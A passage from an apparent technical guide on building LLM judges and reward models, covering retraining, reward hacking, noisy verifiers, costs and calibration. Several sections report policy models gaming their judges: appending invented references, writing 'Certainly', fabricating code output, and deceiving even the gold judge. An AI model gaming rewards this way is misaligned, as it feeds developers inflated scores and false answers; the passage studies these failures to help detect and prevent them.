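The last step also applies to prompted judges. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer versions of a model weren't consistently better judges under the same prompt and could get verdicts wrong that earlier versions got right. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that scores can change when the judge does, even if the responses stay the same. So a developer comparing this month's chatbot with last year's should score both with the new judge.

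### Signs that a judge needs retraining

A much stronger generator, a new format or a new language is reason enough to repeat the tests. Even without labels, the developer can watch for warning signs, such as the judge changing its verdict more often when the order of the responses changes, producing more unreadable verdicts, or giving nearly every response the top score. With a few hundred labelled pairs, the developer can also check whether the judge's lead over its base model has shrunk, or whether a prompted model now does better.

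A judge may be worth retraining even if it shows none of these signs. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the judges trained on weak responses kept their whole lead over the untrained models when judging strong responses, yet retraining added another 4 points on average. The only way to find such a gain is to train a trial judge on the new generators' responses and compare it with the current judge on unseen questions. If the trial judge is better on new responses by more than the margin of error and about as good on old ones, it should replace the current judge.

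## What happens when the judge supplies the reward

The tests in the previous section all use a fixed set of responses, but a policy model keeps writing new ones during training. It can therefore find a kind of response that the judge overrates even if the test set contained almost no examples of it.

Suppose a judge scores nearly everything correctly but gives a 9 to any response that ends with a list of references, real or invented, and one response in 1,000 does. On a fixed test, this flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In training, if one such response appears in a group of eight answers to the same question and the other seven all score 6, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. Such lists then become slightly more common, and the process repeats. Eventually nearly every response may end with invented references, so that a judge that was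 99.9% accurate on the test set overrates almost all of them.

### A gold judge as the reference

Detecting this requires a second measure of quality that isn't used to train the policy model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) introduced such a design. A "gold" model labels the training data for a weaker judge, then scores the policy model trained against that judge. During training, the weaker judge's scores kept rising while the gold model's scores began to fall.

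In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used this design to compare judges with and without written reasoning:

1. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9. This produced about 164,000 labelled examples.
2. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Judges without reasoning learned only the scores, through SFT. Reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning and scores. They then had reinforcement learning (RL) with the squared-error reward described earlier.
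3. The judges supplied the reward for three policy models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps, on prompts that the judges hadn't trained on.
4. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policy models' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The training judges rated almost every run a success, and most policy models eventually scored close to 9. The gold judge's scores differed between runs. With judges that didn't reason, reward hacking was severe by the end of training at every judge size. A larger judge delayed it and allowed the gold judge's score to peak higher, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Neither did a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

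When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges supplied the reward, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policy models trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak than those trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but then got worse.

### Similar agreement, different outcomes

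A developer who had tested these judges only on fixed responses could not have predicted the results. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 test examples (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) and what happened to the policy models:

| Judge | Agreement | Policy models, as scored by the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
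| 4B, reasoning, RL only | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, RL only | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, gold judge's reasoning, then RL | 85.94 | High scores |
| 8B, gold judge's reasoning, then RL | 89.34 | High scores |

The judge with the highest agreement used rubrics that the gold judge had written for each prompt, but the policy models trained on its rewards still learned to exploit it. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement, yet only the one trained on the gold judge's reasoning produced policy models with high scores.

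Reinforcement learning contributed little to that judge beyond better formatting. After supervised fine-tuning, 5% to 10% of the reasoning judges' outputs were malformed, for example because the judge repeated itself without stopping. Reinforcement learning cut this to less than 1%, and the researchers attribute most of the improvement at this stage to having fewer malformed outputs.

The length of the reasoning mattered more. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge reason at three levels of effort and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each. These judges averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and their agreement scores were 79.88, 85.99 and 89.34. Policy models trained with the briefest judge reached high rewards sooner and showed worse reward hacking than those trained with the medium one. Neither judge matched the results of the one that reasoned longest. But a judge trained on longer reasoning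 also copies more of the gold judge's habits, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of thinking longer from that of resembling the gold judge more closely.

The pattern also held for pairwise judging. The judge without reasoning matched 90.0% of the gold judge's choices and led to severe reward hacking, while the reasoning judge matched 94.8% and led to high scores. The researchers tested pairwise judging with only one judge size and one policy model, because training took about six times as long.

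### What the high scores meant

When the researchers read the responses, they found that the high-scoring policy models had learned to deceive the gold judge as well.

The last two rows of the table are therefore not examples of good training. All the policy models exploited their judges, and the runs differed in whether the gold judge detected it. Liu and colleagues take the results as a sign that judges benefit from supervision of their reasoning as well as their verdicts. But a judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning may also learn its weaknesses, so that a response that exploits one exploits the other. The experiments don't test this explanation, but it would explain why judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone didn't produce policies whose exploits the gold judge missed.

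A model judge may favor responses that people don't think are good. If a developer trains a judge on GPT-5's verdicts and then asks GPT-5 to assess the policy model, GPT-5 may miss the same faults that the judge rewarded. A different model is a better check but still not a reliable one, so people have to read some of the responses too. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy model's responses to the baseline's 89.6% of the time, a higher score than Gemini 2.5's 85.2%.

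### Evidence that a cheap judge is good enough

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) reports more reassuring findings. The study used 12 prompted models as judges to train Qwen3 policy models on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question had a rubric, and the judge decided which criteria a response met. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) served as gold judges, and the researchers averaged their results.

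The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter policy model on the difficult questions in HealthBench, the medical set. Agreement is the F1 score of the judge's verdicts against the gold judges':

| Judge | Agreement | Policy model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
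| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| No training | – | 0.16 |

Most judges at least nearly doubled the policy model's score. Averaged over all three subjects, the policy model trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B came within about a point of the best one in each comparison. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer choosing a judge in advance might do worse.

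The weakest judge, LFM2 24B, did have the lowest agreement with the gold judges. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy model trained with it scored 0.03, down from 0.08 before training, and its average response shrank from 808 tokens to about one. But agreement did not predict that training with Qwen3 8B would ruin the policy model, because Qwen3 8B matched the gold judges as often as Gemma 4 26B did. The researchers could not establish why training with Qwen3 8B failed.

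This study might have missed reward hacking for several reasons. The researchers didn't run a dedicated test for it. Their medical runs lasted about 100 steps and produced roughly 96,000 responses, compared with more than a million in the longest runs of Liu and colleagues, whose policy models needed at least 700 steps before their scores jumped. On the legal and financial questions, average response length also grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000. The longer responses may have usefully covered more of the rubric, or the policy models may have learned that the judges reward length. The gold judges' scores can't distinguish between these explanations if the gold judges also favor longer responses.

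### What random errors do

Other studies ask how training responds to errors of a known kind. Most of them use tasks with checkable answers, where the researchers can compare the flawed reward with the true one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the basic formula for a reward of 0 or 1:

expected reward = f + (1 − f − m) × true reward

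f is the share of wrong responses that the judge accepts, and m is the share of correct responses that it rejects. As with random labelling errors in a judge's own training, correct responses usually still earn more on average than wrong ones. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the average reward is 0.8 for a correct response and 0.1 for a wrong one. The averages are equal when f + m = 1, and training favours wrong responses when the sum is higher.

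Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on short programming problems. Unit tests supplied the true reward. With probability p, the researchers reversed every test result for a whole group of responses, which also reverses the sign of every advantage A in the group. The expected advantage is then:

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At an error rate of 20% (p = 0.2), 60% of the training signal remains on average. With error rates up to 20%, the trained model scored within 1 point of what it scored when trained without errors. Its score was about 2 points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. The test had only 90 problems, and given the margin of error, the true loss at 20% could be almost 3 points.

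Reversing the results of individual responses lowered the final score more than reversing whole groups, because it changes which response in the group looks best. At an error rate of 10%, the score was 0.863 with individual reversals and 0.883 with group reversals, compared with 0.884 without errors.

The researchers then replaced the unit tests with judge models that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy model finished at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then dropped to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, but the second is far worse than any result with random errors of up to 30%.

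### Errors that stay the same

Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the claim that training tolerates errors well in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier studies had reported good results from training a model entirely on wrong answers to mathematics problems. Zhu and Kang checked one of those datasets and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, training on the remaining wrong answers gave accuracy 8% to 10% lower than training on correct ones. This was similar to or worse than the accuracy from rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box.

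These errors were systematic. The wrong answers came from the model that the researchers then trained, so the reward reinforced mistakes the model already tended to make and gave the same wrong signal each time a question came up. Real labelling mistakes can work in the same way. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 human-labelled examples in a dataset for writing database queries, and models trained on the original version were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

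The remedy also depends on the kind of error. Cai and colleagues developed a correction that reweights each response according to how often the checker rejects correct answers. In one test, they made the errors depend partly on the answer's format. Training lowered a small model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6% without the correction, and raised it to 31.9% with the correction. The same correction did not help in Zhu and Kang's experiments, where the errors depended on the question.

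Cai and colleagues also compared a judge model with a simple program that checked the final answer. All four policy models had lower average scores when the judge supplied the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 29.6% with the judge and 41.1% with the program. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% with the judge.

### Errors that a policy model can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of checker error by training small models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added one deliberate flaw at a time to an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random errors mainly slowed learning, as did rejecting correct answers, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. In that case, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

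Wrongly accepting answers was more dangerous than wrongly rejecting them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports accuracy of 85.6% with a perfect checker. Accuracy was 64.3% in a run where the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and 0.6% in a run where it accepted any response containing "python".

A model can write "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly, so rewarding that word mostly removed the incentive to improve further. To include "python", however, the model wrote code and then made up the code's output, so the reward reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers.

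Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depends largely on how often the model produces the trigger before training and whether responses with the trigger tend to be right or wrong. The checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to the outcome. In one test, the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. When the researchers made it accept errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained model did worse, apparently because the reward pushed all its answers the same way.

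### Does the kind of error explain the disagreement?

Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of the apparent contradictions disappear when you separate the kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that the policy model can learn to trigger can halt or reverse learning, even if they are rare at first. Errors fixed to particular questions fall in between, because the policy model can't learn to trigger them but longer training doesn't average them away.

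This fits most of the evidence. It explains why a model can tolerate 20% random errors yet fail with a judge that agrees closely with the gold standard on ordinary responses, and why some persistent errors do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines real unit tests that wrongly accept some programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these mistakes inflated the reward during training but didn't change accuracy on new problems, and that they didn't become more common over 800 steps.

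The explanation is weaker for *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. Real judges have biases, so random errors alone can't explain its good results. Training may have ended before the policy models learned to exploit those biases. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) in which researchers deliberately gave rubric judges eight biases. The policy models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A run of 100 steps could therefore end before the problem appears. The biases of the better judges may also have been hard to exploit. No experiment has yet tested these possibilities by training with the same judges for longer.

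Whether a policy model can exploit a judge's error also depends on the policy model itself. A weak model may never produce the response that the judge overrates, while a stronger one produces it quickly. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy model, 44 used a Qwen model, so there is little evidence about how other models behave.

Poor rubrics cause problems in training too. Gupta and Joshi cite *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which a weak medical judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that responses hadn't met. A stronger judge fixed this, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts.

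### Checking the judge during training

A developer can look for these problems by testing the judge on the policy model's current responses throughout training. If people score a small sample every hundred steps or so, the developer can see whether their scores still rise with the judge's, and can return to an earlier checkpoint if they don't. Reading the sample in order of the judge's score, highest first, is a good way to find what the judge overrates.

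More accurate verdicts can also supply part of the reward. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed checker with the perfect one. Where training had stalled, using the perfect checker once every 10 steps was enough to restore most of the learning, but where training had collapsed, they needed it every second step. For advice or stories, the nearest equivalent to a perfect checker would be human verdicts, which few developers could afford that often.

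Another option is to retrain the judge on the responses that fooled it. Gupta and Joshi report that *AdvJudge-Zero* did this for judges that accepted wrong answers containing certain tokens. The average number of wrong acceptances during policy training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses that occurred with the original judges recurred with the retrained ones. A new search still found tokens that made the retrained judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers, so a developer would have to repeat the search after each round of retraining.

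## What each method costs and how to choose

Training a judge can cost less than using it. Liu and colleagues published the hardware and running times for both, which is enough to work out a budget.

### Compute

Compute here is measured in A100-hours (one Nvidia A100 GPU running for an hour). The dollar figures price each A100-hour at $2.74, the hourly rental price of a newer H100 in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A100s usually rent for less, so actual costs would probably be lower.

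| Step | Hardware and time | A100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT of the judge, one epoch | 8 GPUs for 10 hours | 80 | $220 |
| GRPO on the judge, 100 steps | 32 GPUs for 20 hours | 640 | $1,750 |
| Policy training with a reasoning judge, 1,200 steps | 64 GPUs for 120 hours | 7,680 | $21,000 |
| The same with pairwise judging | About six times as long | 46,080 | $126,000 |

The last row is an estimate, because the researchers ran pairwise judging only on a small scale.

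Their reasoning judges did best after two or three epochs of SFT and 100 to 200 steps of GRPO. That training takes 800 to 1,520 A100-hours, or $2,200 to $4,200. Judges without reasoning needed one or two epochs of SFT, which costs at most $440.

Serving the judge took up half of the GPUs in the policy run. That came to 3,840 GPU-hours, or about $10,500, which is 2.5 to 5 times the cost of training the judge. A judge that gives verdicts without reasoning would need far fewer GPUs, but in these experiments such judges led to severe reward hacking.

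The estimated cost per verdict depends on whether the paper's batch size of 1,024 refers to prompts or responses. If it refers to prompts, with eight responses each, the judge gave 9.8 million scores at about 0.1 cents each. If it refers to responses, the judge gave 1.2 million scores at 0.9 cents each.

Renting a model by the token can be much cheaper than reserving GPUs. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites a list price of $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model. At that price, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 982 (the average for the judge that reasoned longest) costs 0.013 cents. Reserved GPUs probably cost more because they sit idle for part of every training step. A host may also charge more for a custom model.

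### Labels

The price of a human verdict depends on the task. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of 8.3 cents for a simple label on a TikTok comment, while a verdict on a how-to procedure cost Chang and colleagues about $6. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 to $1.55 for a preference label, based on dividing a 2022 project's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by its 39,000 to 45,000 examples.

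The table uses a price of $1.30 per verdict for people and Chang and colleagues' price of $15 per 7,000 verdicts for GPT-5. The last row matches the size of Liu and colleagues' training set.

| Examples | One person each | Three people each | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $650 | $1,950 | $1 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | $39,000 | $21 |
| 40,000 | $52,000 | $156,000 | $86 |
| 164,000 | $213,000 | $640,000 | $351 |

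If people label a large training set, their pay dwarfs the compute bill. With GPT-5 as the teacher, compute is the larger item.

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using SFT and then DPO. Language models wrote and labelled the synthetic data for one or two cents per pair, and $200 to $400 of it was enough for high win rates. On helpfulness, human data from HelpSteer3 gave better results than synthetic data for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources was generally no better than spending it all on the better one.

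This is only indirect evidence about judges, because the researchers trained policy models. The two kinds of data also differed in their prompts and responses, and a language model decided which trained model won. Still, a developer with a few hundred dollars should probably buy training labels from a teacher model and use human labels for testing.

Even the synthetic labels could have been cheaper. The labelling model voted 32 times on each pair, and these votes made up 98.5% of the cost of the helpfulness data. Using one vote per pair would have cut the price from 1 cent to about 0.05 cents. On average, 91.9% of the votes on a pair agreed with the majority, so most of the extra votes made no difference to the result.

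### Dividing labels between SFT and reinforcement learning

A developer who plans to use both stages has to decide how many labels each one gets. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, tried different splits on mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness, using models with up to 14 billion parameters. The exact split mattered little. For a developer willing to accept 90% of the best score, the acceptable splits covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. Splits that worked for a small model usually worked for a larger one too, so the researchers suggest this procedure:

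1. Train the smallest model in the family five times with the full label budget, giving SFT 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of it.
2. Keep the splits that score within 5% to 10% of the best.
3. Train the large model with the midpoint of that range.

Suppose the five scores are 70, 76, 78, 77 and 72. With a 5% tolerance, the threshold is 74.1, so the acceptable range runs from 25% to 75% and its midpoint is 50%. In the researchers' runs, the chosen split met the 5% tolerance for the larger model in 94.3% of cases.

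The study didn't train any judges, and there are good reasons not to copy its numbers. Its tolerance is too loose, since 95% of 80% accuracy is 76%, and a 4-point loss is as large as many of the gains from a better training method. The training and test data came from the same source, so the results don't show which split helps with new generators. Judge training can also use the same gold label twice, first to select judgments for SFT and then as the reward in reinforcement learning.

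SFT used a small share of the training examples for published judges, about 7% in Think-J and 12% in RM-R1. The five-run trial is still worth copying for a judge, scored by consistent accuracy on unseen questions with a tolerance of about 1 point.

The study leaves out compute because annotation usually costs more. It estimates at most $0.0003 of compute per training example, compared with $0.50 to $1 for a human label. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges needed $0.013 to $0.025 of compute per example, so a developer who uses a cheap teacher can't ignore the cost of compute.

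### Correcting a judge without training it

A few dozen labels are rarely enough to fine-tune a judge, but they can show how its scores differ from people's. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, leave the judge as it is and correct its output with a regression. For a choice between A and B, their method, Bridge, has three steps:

1. Find the probability p that the judge gives to "B". A developer can read it from the token probabilities or, if the judge reasons first, sample 50 judgments and count.
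2. Convert it to a score, z = ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit this formula to the human labels:

P(people prefer B) = σ( (z − γx) / β − α )

Here β corrects overconfidence and α corrects a general lean towards one answer. The optional x is a feature such as the difference in length between the responses, and γ measures how far the judge's weight on that feature differs from people's. For scores from 1 to 5, the method fits a cutoff between each pair of neighbouring scores.

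Suppose the judge gives "B" a probability of 90%, so z is 2.20. If the fit gives β = 2 and α = 0.3, with no extra feature, the corrected probability is σ(0.80) = 69%. With these values, the correction changes the verdict only when the judge gave "B" between 50% and 65%. It keeps the judge's scores in the same order, so it can't repair a judge that mistakes bad responses for good ones.

The researchers tested six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Prometheus 2, with 20 to 320 human labels. The corrected probabilities were more accurate and better calibrated than the raw ones on both Chatbot Arena and BigGen Bench, a set of responses with detailed rubrics. Ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also helped, but did worse than Bridge on BigGen Bench. Putting labelled examples in the judge's prompt worked poorly by comparison.

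With extra features, the regression also shows where judges and people differ. All six judges gave length less weight than people did, although judge models are usually criticised for favouring long responses. A developer who penalised long responses to correct that supposed bias would have moved these judges further from human opinion.

Sampling 50 judgments makes each verdict about 50 times as expensive, and the correction is only as good as the assumed formula. A developer also has to refit the correction whenever the judge changes. Related methods need similarly few labels for a panel of judges. *DIAL* (2026) calibrates panels with 60 to 300 labels, and *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) needed 75 on RewardBench when it kept every judge, but more than 300 when it kept only the best five.

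With 500 labels, training can already do better than correction. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, took 46 test sets from published papers and replaced each paper's own method with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every possible answer. With only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of them. On 13 tasks where it fell short, they measured how much of the gap 500 training labels and a validation set could close:

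| Use of the labels | Median share of the gap closed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating Jev's probabilities | 23% | $0.04 |
| Rewriting the questions, then calibrating | 72% | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuning a small classifier | 59% | 0.37 GPU-hours |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 97% | 1.03 GPU-hours |

LoRA trains small matrices added to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. Most of these tasks involve classifying ordinary text, so the results may not carry over to judging long responses.

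### The methods side by side

The compute figures below come from Liu and colleagues' training set of about 164,000 examples. Costs per verdict assume 1,000 input tokens and an 8-billion-parameter judge, except for Jev's, which is a measured median. A dash means no suitable figure is available.

| Method | Gold labels | Written explanations | Teacher model | A100-hours | Cents per verdict | Unfamiliar material |
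|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | None | No | No | None | 0.005 (Jev) | Jev matched the original method on 12 of 46 test sets |
| Statistical correction | 20–320 | No | No | None | Judge's own, or about 50 times that | Beat the raw judge on new questions |
| SFT on verdicts | 500 (narrow task) to 960,000 (FLAMe) | No | Optional | 80–160 | 0.005 | F1 of 49.4 on a new safety task |
| Rejection sampling | 2.5 million (FARE) | No | Optional | – | – | FARE-20B gained 5 points on JudgeBench |
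| DPO | 20,000–680,000 pairs | No | Optional | – | – | 1.6–5.5 points lower on stronger generators |
| GRPO on verdicts | 22,000 (J1) | No | No | 640–1,280 | – | F1 of 82.2 on the same safety task |
| Distillation, then GRPO | 10,500 (Think-J) to 164,000 | From the teacher | Yes | 800–1,520 | 0.013 | GRPO added 1 point on RMB, where SFT on verdicts lost 6.6 |
| Self-distillation | Under 40,476 | One per example | No | – | – | 2.2–2.9 points above Dr. GRPO |
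| Rubrics | 6,000 (CDRRM) | One rubric per prompt | Yes | – | – | Works on similar criteria, untested on conflicting ones |
| User-written rules | 10,939 (AdaGuard) to 80,000 (DynaGuard) | For some or all | Yes (DynaGuard) | – | – | 13–16 points lower on each other's tests |

The last column mixes different tests, so it can't rank the methods.

### A narrow task with stable criteria

1. Write down the criteria, including conventions that the labels' names don't reveal. Šuppa and Kopčan blame unstated conventions for 18 of the 34 cases where Jev fell short. In one dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. They gave 150 posts this label, while Jev gave it to 85.
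2. Collect a few hundred human labels and test a prompted model on them. If it is accurate enough, stop there.
3. If it ranks responses well but is too generous or too confident, use some of the labels for a statistical correction and keep the rest for testing.
4. If it makes real mistakes, collect about 500 training labels and a validation set, then fine-tune a model with LoRA. The 876 to 1,500 labels this took in Šuppa and Kopčan's experiments would cost $1,100 to $2,000, and the GPU time about $3.

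SFT on verdicts is a reasonable choice here because its main weakness, poor performance on unfamiliar tasks, matters least. Using a judge to supply rewards requires more caution because of the risk of reward hacking.

### A general judge for changing models

Here too, a prompted model is worth trying first. GPT-5 scored about 20 points higher on JudgeBench than the larger of the two FARE judges, and switching to a newer prompted model requires no training.

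Training a judge saves money only if it gives enough verdicts to recover the training cost. Training a reasoning judge on GPT-5's labels costs up to about $4,500. If it replaces Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.5 cents for 1,000 input tokens, it recovers that cost after about 930,000 verdicts. If it replaces a prompted Qwen3-32B, at about 0.09 cents including reasoning, it needs six million verdicts, which would take more than eight years at 2,000 a day. Training a judge for evaluation alone therefore rarely saves money, but a single reinforcement learning run can use that many verdicts.

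If training is worthwhile, the best-supported recipe is a short distillation stage followed by GRPO, using varied questions and responses from several current generators. The developer should keep some questions out of training and repeat the retraining trial when much stronger generators appear.

Pointwise scoring avoids the sixfold slowdown when the judge's scores are used as a reward. The budget should also include human scoring. Scoring 100 responses every 100 steps would take 1,200 human verdicts over a full run and cost about $1,600, compared with $21,000 for compute.

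### A judge for rules that change often

If the rules will change, the judge should read them with each case, so that revising them doesn't require retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that work this way. They are based on an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

Training a judge on one collection of policies is risky if later revisions might differ from it. On the two policy tests that Feng and colleagues used, Jev scored 82.4% and 83.6% with no further training. Their own 8-billion-parameter judge scored 7 points higher than Jev on the test that resembled its training data and 7 points lower on the other. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a much smaller judge. Adding policies to its training data raised its score on similar policies from 64.8 to 70.3 but hardly changed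 its scores on two other benchmarks.

A developer could therefore proceed as follows:

1. Start with a prompted model or an open one that reads policies, and label a small test set for every rule.
2. At each revision, run the judge on the same responses under the old and new rules. Verdicts should change where the revision matters and stay the same elsewhere.
3. Train a judge only if the errors persist after the rules have been clarified. The training set should include cases where the policy changes but the response doesn't.
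4. If the volume is high, let a small, fast classifier pick out the cases that need the slower judge. OpenAI does this in areas such as biology and self-harm, yet its safety reasoning has still used up to 16% of total compute in some launches.

It may be worth training a separate classifier for a rule that is heavily used and no longer changes. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its models that read a written policy.
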